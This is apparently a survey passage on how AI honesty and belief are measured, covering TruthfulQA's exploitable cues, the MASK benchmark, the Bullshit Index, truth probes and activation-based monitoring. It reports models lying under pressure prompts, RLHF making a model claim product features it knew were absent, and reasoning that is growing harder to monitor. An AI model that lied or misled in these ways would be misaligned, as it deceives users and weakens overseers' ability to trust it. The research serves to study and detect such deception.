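The trend had ended by January 2025, when Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models often scored highest, and that scores seemed to improve with size even before post-training. Post-training raised scores further. A high score now reflects both what a model knows and its tendency to state it, and the test doesn't separate the two.

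Many researchers used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which had a more basic flaw. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), a post by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, showed that simple cues could identify most of the right answers without the question. One cue is that two answers with the same meaning must both be wrong, since only one answer is right. For example, one question offers four accounts of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", and two of them say it is about smoking weed and about smoking marijuana. Another cue is that the right answer is often the odd one out. On a sample of 256 questions, the two cues could in theory give 79.6% accuracy, though Turner thinks this is a slight overestimate. A program that used a language model to apply the cues, without showing it the question, reached about 67%. Random guessing would give 22%, and GPT-4 had scored 60% at its release.

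Evans, Chua and Lin replaced this version with one that offers one true and one false answer, similar in form where possible. They doubt that models had relied much on the cues, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the longer lists. This is weak evidence by itself, since guessing succeeds half the time with two options and less than a quarter of the time with the longer lists, so a model that used the cues could still score higher on the new version. The close correlation between the two sets of scores is stronger evidence. Other cues are harder to remove. According to the web page *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers in TruthfulQA begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

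### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, object that developers often report truthfulness scores as evidence of honesty. A model that learns more facts will score higher on TruthfulQA even if it is no less willing to lie. Their benchmark therefore measures belief and statement separately. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, and each goes through these steps:

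1. The evaluator starts from a proposition with a known truth value T, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%, so this is true.)
2. The model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they give its belief, B. Otherwise the model has "no belief".
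3. The model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to say something false. It might have to write a press statement for a client whom the truth would embarrass. Its reply gives the statement, S.
4. A judge translates the replies into values for the proposition, and a program compares them. Comparing S with B measures honesty, and comparing B with T measures accuracy.

The poverty example can turn out in six ways:

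| Belief B | Statement S | Is S true? | Is B accurate? | Honesty label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No | Honest |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No | Lie |
| Above 5% | Evades the point | No clear claim | Yes | Neither |
| No consistent belief | Either value | Depends on the value | No belief | Neither |

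In the fourth row, the model accidentally produces a true statement while trying to produce a false one, so it passes the truthfulness test of Evans and colleagues but fails an honesty test. The third row has the opposite results because the model produces a false statement while trying to produce a true one.

The third row also shows a weakness in the design. The pressure prompt always pushes towards a false value. With a yes-or-no proposition, a model that already holds the false belief can follow the pressure and still count as honest, because its statement matches its belief. Only a model with the correct belief has to resist the pressure. Ignorance can therefore raise the honesty score, although the benchmark aims to measure honesty separately from knowledge.

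### What the scores show

The headline honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all examples in which the model lies. Evasions and missing beliefs therefore count in the model's favour. These are some of the results from Ren and colleagues, with the "neither" column worked out from the others:

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
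| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 23.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the largest share of honest answers of the models tested, but Llama 3.2 1B had the best honesty score. Few of its answers counted as lies because it rarely had both a consistent belief and a clear statement to compare. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were honest equally often, but their honesty scores differ by more than 16 points because Llama 3.1 405B gave more noncommittal answers.

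When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if any of the ten replies was a lie, the share of prompts on which GPT-4o lied rose from 44.5% to 63.0%.

Ren and colleagues also found that models trained with more computation were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). Some of the fall in honesty scores comes from how the scoring treats examples labelled neither honest nor a lie. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of these examples fell from 68.7% for the smallest model to 27.6% for the largest, while the share of lies rose from 15.4% to 49.2%. Among only the examples labelled honest or a lie, the honest share still fell from 51% to 32%. When Ren and colleagues excluded cases where the model had no belief, the correlation between computation and honesty weakened but stayed negative. Larger models do seem to have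 lied more readily, though by less than the original honesty scores suggest.

Newer scores vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores of about 45% for Code World Model, a coding model from Meta, and 88.3% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. If this is the standard score, gpt-oss-120b rarely lied, but we can't tell from the figure whether it told the truth or avoided taking a position.

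Researchers can also raise the score by intervening in a model's internal activity. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%, and describes the score as the fraction of honest answers. But Ren and colleagues found that the same model answered honestly in 24.7% of cases and avoided lying in 55.1%, so the 53.6% almost certainly includes evasions.

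It is also unclear how well MASK honesty scores predict deception in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) tested 12 models on MASK and in a game where an impostor has to deceive the other players. Honesty scores had no statistically significant relationship with success as an impostor, and GPT-5 scored high on honesty but was about average at the game. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and a model may be good at deceiving when a game requires it without being inclined to lie to users.

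### Whether a neutral question reveals a belief

MASK's honesty label depends on how well it measures a model's beliefs. Ren and colleagues define a belief as the answer a model gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that related answers agree. They argue that such answers behave like beliefs because they are stable and carry over to other questions. For example, a model that says Paris is the capital of France should also direct a traveller looking for the French capital to Paris. They also say that larger models pass the consistency checks more often.

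The checks rule out random guesses better than they rule out stable errors of recall. Kim and colleagues found many questions that a model answered wrongly as first worded but correctly in some paraphrase. Gekhman and colleagues' example of the Volvo B58 is more awkward still. The model would usually write "BMW", though a probe of its activations ranked the correct answers highest. A neutral question would probably record BMW as its belief. If the model then wrote "Volvo" under pressure, MASK would call this a lie, while someone who trusted the probe would call it honest. (Researchers who try to read beliefs from activations face difficulties of their own.)

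A neutral prompt also carries incentives, because it addresses the model as a helpful assistant, and post-training may have taught the model which answers people prefer from an assistant. A model that had learned to repeat a convenient falsehood in every ordinary conversation would pass the consistency checks, and MASK would record the falsehood as its belief. This would look just like the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues feared. MASK is therefore better at detecting models that change their answers under pressure than models that consistently give the same false answer.

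As a further check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, after it had replied to a pressure prompt, to step out of its role and say whether the reply was true. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled honest or lie. But about 67% of such cases in GPT-4o's main results were lies, so labelling every reply a lie would match about two-thirds of the time. Because the follow-up is another question asked without pressure, the agreement confirms that the model's unpressured answers are fairly stable, but it does not show that they express beliefs.

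Ren and colleagues' definition of lying requires that the speaker wants to be believed, but the benchmark does not test for this intent. They build the intent into the scenarios, which describe realistic situations where a false reply could deceive someone. But when a model drafts a misleading press release at a user's request, it is debatable whether the model asserts the contents or only writes them for the user.

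Judges disagree about when a model is asserting a claim. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested the judge Jev on examples where a model continues a user's draft that already contains a false claim, such as that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter. Jev flagged 13 replies as lies that were not lies according to MASK's labels. In 11 of these, MASK's judge had decided that the model made no commitment, while Jev counted extending the claim as asserting it, though neither judge misread the text.

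The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from more than 100 AI researchers and officials, warns that current tests often have weak construct validity for abstract concepts such as deception. MASK, for example, gives a clear procedure for finding contradictions between a model's answers in two settings, but calling these contradictions lies requires further assumptions about belief and intent.

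### Bullshit as indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, as when a student bluffs through an essay without having done the reading. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to contradict it. In 2024 the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT. They distinguish soft bullshit, which only requires indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing.

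"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, because it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention to tell the truth, and any it does have come from its design, which aims at text that resembles human writing. The paper makes a more tentative case for hard bullshit, which depends on whether a program can intend to pass itself off as an ordinary conversation partner. It also rejects the word "hallucination" because the word suggests that the model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. According to the paper, the same process produces true and false sentences, so accurate answers are bullshit too.

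Hicks and his co-authors distinguish language models from stones, which also have no intention to tell the truth, on the grounds that stones don't produce sentences that look like assertions. The second branch of their argument is easier to challenge because it relies on the aim of pretraining, whereas developers also post-train models on tasks that reward correct answers. Whether this makes a model care about truth is a philosophical question, but researchers can try to measure whether its claims depend on what it represents as true.

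### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose such a measure. For each statement they record the probability p that the model gives to its being true, and its explicit claim y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, with r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of p for the statements the model claims are true and false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements claimed to be true. The quantity r is an ordinary correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that the two are unrelated.

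Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Its index depends on what it then claims:

| Claims about the four statements | r | BI |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |
| True, true, true, false | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| True, true, true, true | Undefined | Undefined |

The first model is sincere and the second lies systematically, but both have a low index because their claims depend on their beliefs. The sign of r distinguishes them. The salesperson in the last row, who says yes to everything, is a typical bullshitter in the everyday sense, but the measure can't identify this case because the index is undefined when claims never vary.

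Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of post-training that rewards replies people rate highly. They tested two small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. Each model acted as a shop assistant, with private information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that it did:

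| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the model less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. The result also bears on the philosophers' claim. Since the index can't exceed 1, it was at most about 0.72 before RLHF, so the models' claims depended on their beliefs to some extent. Hicks and his co-authors could answer that a bullshitter can beat chance without caring about truth. But then no correlation would be evidence against their claim, which would be about what models are rather than how they behave.

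The experiment is good evidence that rewarding satisfaction alone can produce false sales talk. It is weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, whose developers often also train them to avoid confident falsehoods. Liang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on another set of scenarios and reported indexes of 0.987 and 0.952, close to complete indifference. But in all of these scenarios the assistant had negative information, such as a fund's high risks. A perfectly honest model would hold much the same belief and make the same claim every time, leaving little or no variation to correlate, so a high index in this test needn't mean indifference. The published correlations of −0.13 and −0.48 also don't match the reported indexes, which the formula would give for correlations of 0.013 and 0.048.

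The belief measure has the same weakness as MASK's. Liang and colleagues take p from the probability of the first token in the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, so they compare one kind of output with another.

They also had a language model label replies for kinds of bullshit. One is empty rhetoric, which sounds persuasive but adds no substance. For example, when asked which televisions had an OLED screen, one model replied after RLHF that two sets of unspecified type could potentially offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. Another is paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Paltering became 57.8% more common in the shop scenarios after RLHF, and its estimated harm to customers' choices nearly doubled. The evidence from these labels is less certain than the evidence on false claims about features. People who labelled a sample hardly agreed with one another,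 scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a statistic similar to kappa. The language model's agreement with their majority label ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.80.

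## Finding what a model believes from its internal activity

MASK treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, but post-training can shape that answer too. Researchers can pay people for accurate forecasts, using a formula that makes honest reporting the most profitable. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a language model can't receive the payment and may not care about money. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which they can't do with a human brain, so many look for beliefs in the model's activations, usually with a probe.

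### How to build a truth probe

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes on several sets of statements. One set has 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. For each sentence, they recorded one layer's activations at the final full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per sentence. They fitted a list of weights, w, on 70% of the sentences and tested it on the other 30%.

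With h for a sentence's activations and μ for the average over the training sentences, the probe's output is

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The dot means multiplying each number in h − μ by its weight in w and adding up the results. If a model had only two activations per sentence and w were (2, −1), a sentence with h − μ = (1, 0.5) would get a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving the activations along it raises the probability of "true".

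Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used an even simpler probe, the direction found by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Directions fitted to one topic also worked on other topics and sentence structures. This was early evidence that models represent truth in a simple form shared across many subjects.

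### A method without labels

Labelled examples are a limitation if we want to know what a model believes about questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied instead on the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true. They turned each question into a pair of texts, for example "Is Paris in France? Yes" (x⁺) and "Is Paris in France? No" (x⁻). They also subtracted the average activations of the "yes" texts and of the "no" texts separately, so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word was present. They then fitted a probe that minimises the sum of two losses:

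consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The consistency loss is low when the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, and the confidence loss penalises this. For the Paris pair, four possible probes would score as follows:

| p("Yes") | p("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
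|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right, so researchers need other information to decide which end of the direction means "true". A deeper problem is that any property belonging to exactly one text in each pair gives a low loss. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of being believed by most Westerners, which would do about as well as truth on both losses.

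### Negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on labelled statements such as "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had been trained on some other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues' method also failed on negations.

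Poulis and colleagues found a more striking failure in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar sentences. On negated sentences, its AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0. The activations still separated true sentences from false ones, but in the opposite direction, so the probe almost always scored false sentences higher than true ones.

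Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explain such reversals with two directions. One, G, indicates truth in every sentence. The other, P, indicates truth in affirmative sentences but falsehood in negated ones. Compared with the average for its type of sentence, each statement then has these activations:

| Sentence | True? | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | G + P |
| Paris is in Australia | No | −G − P |
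| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | G − P |
| Paris is not in France | No | −G + P |

A probe built by subtracting averages learns the direction G + P if it is trained only on affirmative sentences. Its score for a true negated sentence is (G + P) · (G − P), which equals |G|² − |P|². If P is longer than G, the score is negative and the probe labels the true sentence false. Training on both kinds of sentence and keeping only G fixes this. *Social Priors* (2026) used this method on the open model Qwen3-32B and reached an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements.

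Poulis and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, G accounted for more than P, and probes trained on affirmative sentences began to work on negated ones.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures to generalise more to the models than to the probes themselves. In eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including chemical symbols and Spanish translations, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes generalised on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. In the stronger models, the choice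 of probe made little difference.

Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, or anything better than chance, as a success. They also used one layer per model. For the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it was layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found G and P equally strong, so the choice of layer may explain some of the failures in smaller models.

### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

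- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are logically consistent and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same decoding method works across different subjects.
- Use: the model draws on the representation, in the way an agent draws on beliefs, to decide what to write.

Some critics consider the search for beliefs in a language model misguided because the model only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein don't assume that models have beliefs, and they accept that no representation may meet the conditions for belief.

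Truth probes do best on accuracy. In Bao and colleagues' tests, all four kinds of probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on statements about animals. When the researchers replaced Llama 3.1 8B's weights with random numbers, the same probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes had therefore relied on information the model learned in training.

Researchers can only measure a probe's accuracy on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. For example, true statements are usually also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably capture a mixture of truth and widely accepted belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that even a probe that generalises well may track how likely or coherent a statement is.

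*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) works out one such confusion exactly. Suppose the truth is a secret bit, 0 or 1, and every training example requires the model to report it honestly. The true answer and the required answer are then always the same, so the probe could have learned either. When the task calls for a lie, the two answers are opposites. Any two cases that the probe ranks correctly by truth are then ranked wrongly by the required answer, so its AUROCs for the two add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.3 at detecting the truth scores 0.7 at detecting the required answer. Another 2026 study reported an AUROC of 0.374 for prompted deception, which might come from a probe that had learned the required answer instead of the truth. In such cases, the true bit can still be recoverable from the activations.

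One way to separate the two is to train on examples where they differ. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) proposes a probe trained on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with the instructions. It tests this probe and eight earlier ones while a model plays a character who denies the facts. It scores the probes against the model's "default belief", the answer the model gives consistently in five samples as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. MASK defines belief similarly. The test excludes questions that the assistant answers wrongly, so every belief in it is true. It therefore can't distinguish a probe that tracks the model's beliefs from one that tracks truth.

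A conversation can also change a probe's output. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answers, froze it, and applied it again after the user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the probe's output followed whichever answer the model kept. The model may have changed its belief, or the probe may only detect the model's current answer. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions don't settle which, because they leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over a conversation.

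Coherence is harder to establish. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes did better than chance on all six topics, though less well with "or" on three of them. But for beliefs to be coherent, a probe that gives one statement a probability of 0.9 and another 0.8 should give the two joined by "and" a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. AUROC can't test this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

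The results on uniformity are mixed. Bao and colleagues' probes, trained only on simple statements, also worked to some extent on exam questions and trivia. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each trivia question from Llama 3.1 8B, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. One probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it rejected only about 7% of the correct answers but accepted about 65% of the wrong ones, so it is modestly useful for filtering answers but far from a reliable test of what the model believes.

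Poulis and colleagues found that probes generalised poorly to statements that take several steps to check. One set of statements gave the number of cities in a list of five that are in a given country, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of 0.82 on it, while a probe trained on the same kind of statement about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on it. In arithmetic, probes trained on one-step sums like "37 + 15 = 52" did much worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step ones.

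The truth direction also changed when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each simple factual statement. In many layers, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the old one. With instructions like this, though, probes trained on one-step arithmetic transferred perfectly to simple facts.

These models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't check what the models would have answered. The probe's poor results on three-step sums may mean the model hadn't worked out the answers, in which case there was no accurate belief to find. Its poor transfer from statements about two cities to statements about five is better evidence against a single truth direction, because a different probe could separate true from false five-city statements fairly well. Herrmann and Levinstein would still accept a more complicated decoder as uniform if it worked across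 subjects, for example one that read later layers for more complicated sentences.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

A probe with a high AUROC can decode whether a statement is true, but the model may not act on that information, as Gekhman and colleagues' Volvo B58 example suggests.

To test for use, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false. They then shifted its activations along the truth direction, from the true side to the false side, and measured the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". In simplified form, the change is

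h′ = h − αw

where α sets the size of the shift. If the model systematically becomes more likely to call true statements false, it was probably using something along that direction. Bao and colleagues describe Marks and Tegmark's directions as highly causal, but didn't run this kind of test on their own.

This is much better evidence of belief than a probe's accuracy alone. But because the model had been asked for a verdict on the statement, a direction that represented only the verdict it was about to give would pass the same test. A large enough shift in almost any direction might also disrupt the model, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of random shifts of the same size.

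Herrmann and Levinstein suggest checking whether a model's internal representation of truth affects its decisions. For example, a user who wants to stay dry in the rain might ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation partly functions as a belief.

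Even then, the right prediction depends on the model's goal. A model whose goal was to get the user wet would use the same belief about umbrellas to recommend the apple. Grammar is easier to test because the correct effect is known in advance. If researchers change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should follow it with "is" instead of "are". Researchers have likewise tested internal models of board games. No comparable test yet covers beliefs across many subjects and tasks.

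### Internal monitoring in practice

AI companies have begun to use internal activity to check their models, although these questions remain unsettled. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how neural networks work. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith and other team members described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

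One reason for Anthropic's change is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A truth probe tests for one property that researchers choose in advance. Newer tools translate activations into text, so they can reveal things that researchers didn't think to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two copies of a model trained together. One copy turns activations into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both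 copies when the rebuilt activations closely match the originals.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model took a situation to be a test, although it hadn't written this anywhere. The researchers checked such findings with other methods because training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being accurate or even readable. In principle, the two copies could converge on wording that helps to rebuild the activations but misleads a human reader. Even an accurate description would show only what the activations contain, so researchers would need interventions to find out whether that content affects the model's behavior.

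Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that these descriptions helped automated auditors investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

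## Understanding defined by performance on tests

Researchers use probes to look for beliefs inside a model. On the behavioural view of understanding, evaluators don't need to look inside, because understanding a subject consists in answering questions about it well. A test then samples an ability, and the evaluator has to decide which questions to include and how good the answers must be. (Researchers who tie understanding to a model's internal structure rely on other evidence.)

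In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) turn this view into a mathematical definition. They follow the philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that our concept of a thing is just our concept of its practical effects. By this principle, we should accept that an agent understands arithmetic if everything it does fits that claim, whatever produces the behaviour. Peirce's principle is broader than Bridgman's, which tied each concept to a single procedure, because it covers every observable effect. Leyton-Brown and Shoham narrow it to answers to questions, which leaves out, for example, a dog that follows a command.

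### A good average and almost no absurd answers

People always understand some particular subject, such as magnetism or Buddhism. Leyton-Brown and Shoham represent the subject by a set of questions, with a probability for each one so that common or important questions can count for more. A scoring function S gives every answer a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". For a question q drawn at random and the agent's answer a, the agent understands the subject if and only if

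average of S(q, a) ≥ PG

probability that S(q, a) = 0 ≤ RID

PG is a passing grade, such as 0.7, and RID is a very low limit on ridiculous answers. The score for "I don't know" depends on the question. That answer might be ridiculous for 1 + 1 but perfect for whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science.

Ordinary exams have a passing grade but no separate limit on absurd answers. An evaluator can set one by choosing a test length and requiring a 95% chance that the agent gives no absurd answers on the test. For 100 questions, this means (1 − RID)^100 = 0.95, where RID is the probability of an absurd answer to each question. RID is then about 0.05%, or roughly one absurd answer in 2,000.

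Nobody can ask every question in a large subject, but a random sample gives a known degree of confidence. These are the highest rates of absurd answers that remain plausible, at 95% confidence, after a test with no absurd answers and after one with three:

| Questions asked | No absurd answers | Three absurd answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.13% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.94% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.094% |
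| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.009% |

An agent has to answer about 5,840 questions without a single absurd answer to show that its rate of absurd answers is below 0.05%. Three absurd answers in 10,000 are too many to confirm this. Estimating the average score takes far fewer questions. If an agent averages 0.9 on 100 questions, its true average is above 0.81, at the same level of confidence.

If a person charges $10 to assess each answer, 10,000 answers cost $100,000, and the developer has to pay again whenever the model changes. An automatic judge is cheaper, but one that wrongly marked one answer in 1,000 as absurd would cause even a perfect model to fail. The judges in earlier sections made mistakes much more often, though not all of their mistakes would involve wrongly marking an answer as absurd.

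Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest asking for explanations to reduce the number of test questions needed. If a model supplies a correct program for multiplication, the evaluator can give it credit for every multiplication question that the program covers. If those questions make up half the subject, the remaining uncertainty is halved. This works only if the model actually used the program and would use it every time.

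They concluded in 2024 that language models understood very limited subjects, such as the capitals of countries, but no demanding ones. Their example was a ChatGPT session from November 2023, so this conclusion is out of date, though their definition may still apply. They also note that people writing the test questions may leave out things that seem too obvious to ask. They doubt that this is a serious problem, because a model without such background knowledge would presumably fail harder questions too.

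### Degrees of understanding

*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) develops a formal logic that can express that one person understands something better than another, which a single threshold can't. For example, a child who explains that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around it understands the orbit by the standards of a classroom, but not by those of an astrophysics seminar. In the logic, an agent understands why a statement is true at level n, roughly, if it knows the statement and has an explanation of at least grade n that holds in every situation it considers possible. Level 1 is minimal understanding, level 2 is everyday understanding, and ideal understanding means reaching every level.

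This formal definition doesn't specify how to measure understanding. Wei lets whoever applies the logic decide what makes one explanatory standard stricter than another, and an evaluator would still need a test to find out which explanations a model has. The logic is more useful for stating conclusions carefully, since a model that fails at level 3 may still understand at level 1.

### Keystones and potemkins

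School exams contain far fewer than 5,840 questions, yet we trust them to measure whether a student understands. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why this is reasonable for people. There are countless conceivable ways to misunderstand a concept, but people misunderstand it in only a few, and good exam questions detect all of those.

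In their framework, X is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of strings that a person can label correctly only by having the correct interpretation:

if f is a human interpretation, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone, then f = f*

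Take the haiku, a poem with three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people misunderstand it in only two ways:

| Interpretation | "A haiku has 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem | A 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who accepts any three-line poem | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A language model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

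Among the people in the table, only those with the correct interpretation accept the definition, so the definition alone is a keystone. The model also accepts the definition, but it wrongly accepts the 5-8-5 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this kind of mistake a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, which were only façades. Once the table includes the model, accepting the definition no longer guarantees the correct interpretation, so the evaluator has to add the 5-8-5 poem to the test. If models could make any pattern of mistakes, the evaluator would have to ask about every string in X.

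Keystones are therefore valid for language models if every misinterpretation a model has is one that a person could also have. Without that assumption, a score of 95% on a sample of exam questions still predicts about 95% on other questions of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the model can use the concepts elsewhere. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's random sampling requires no assumption about how a model errs, which is why it takes so many more questions.

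### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by testing seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, then checked whether a model that had given one could recognise examples of the concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

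The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but were much worse at using them. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and then stated that it didn't rhyme.

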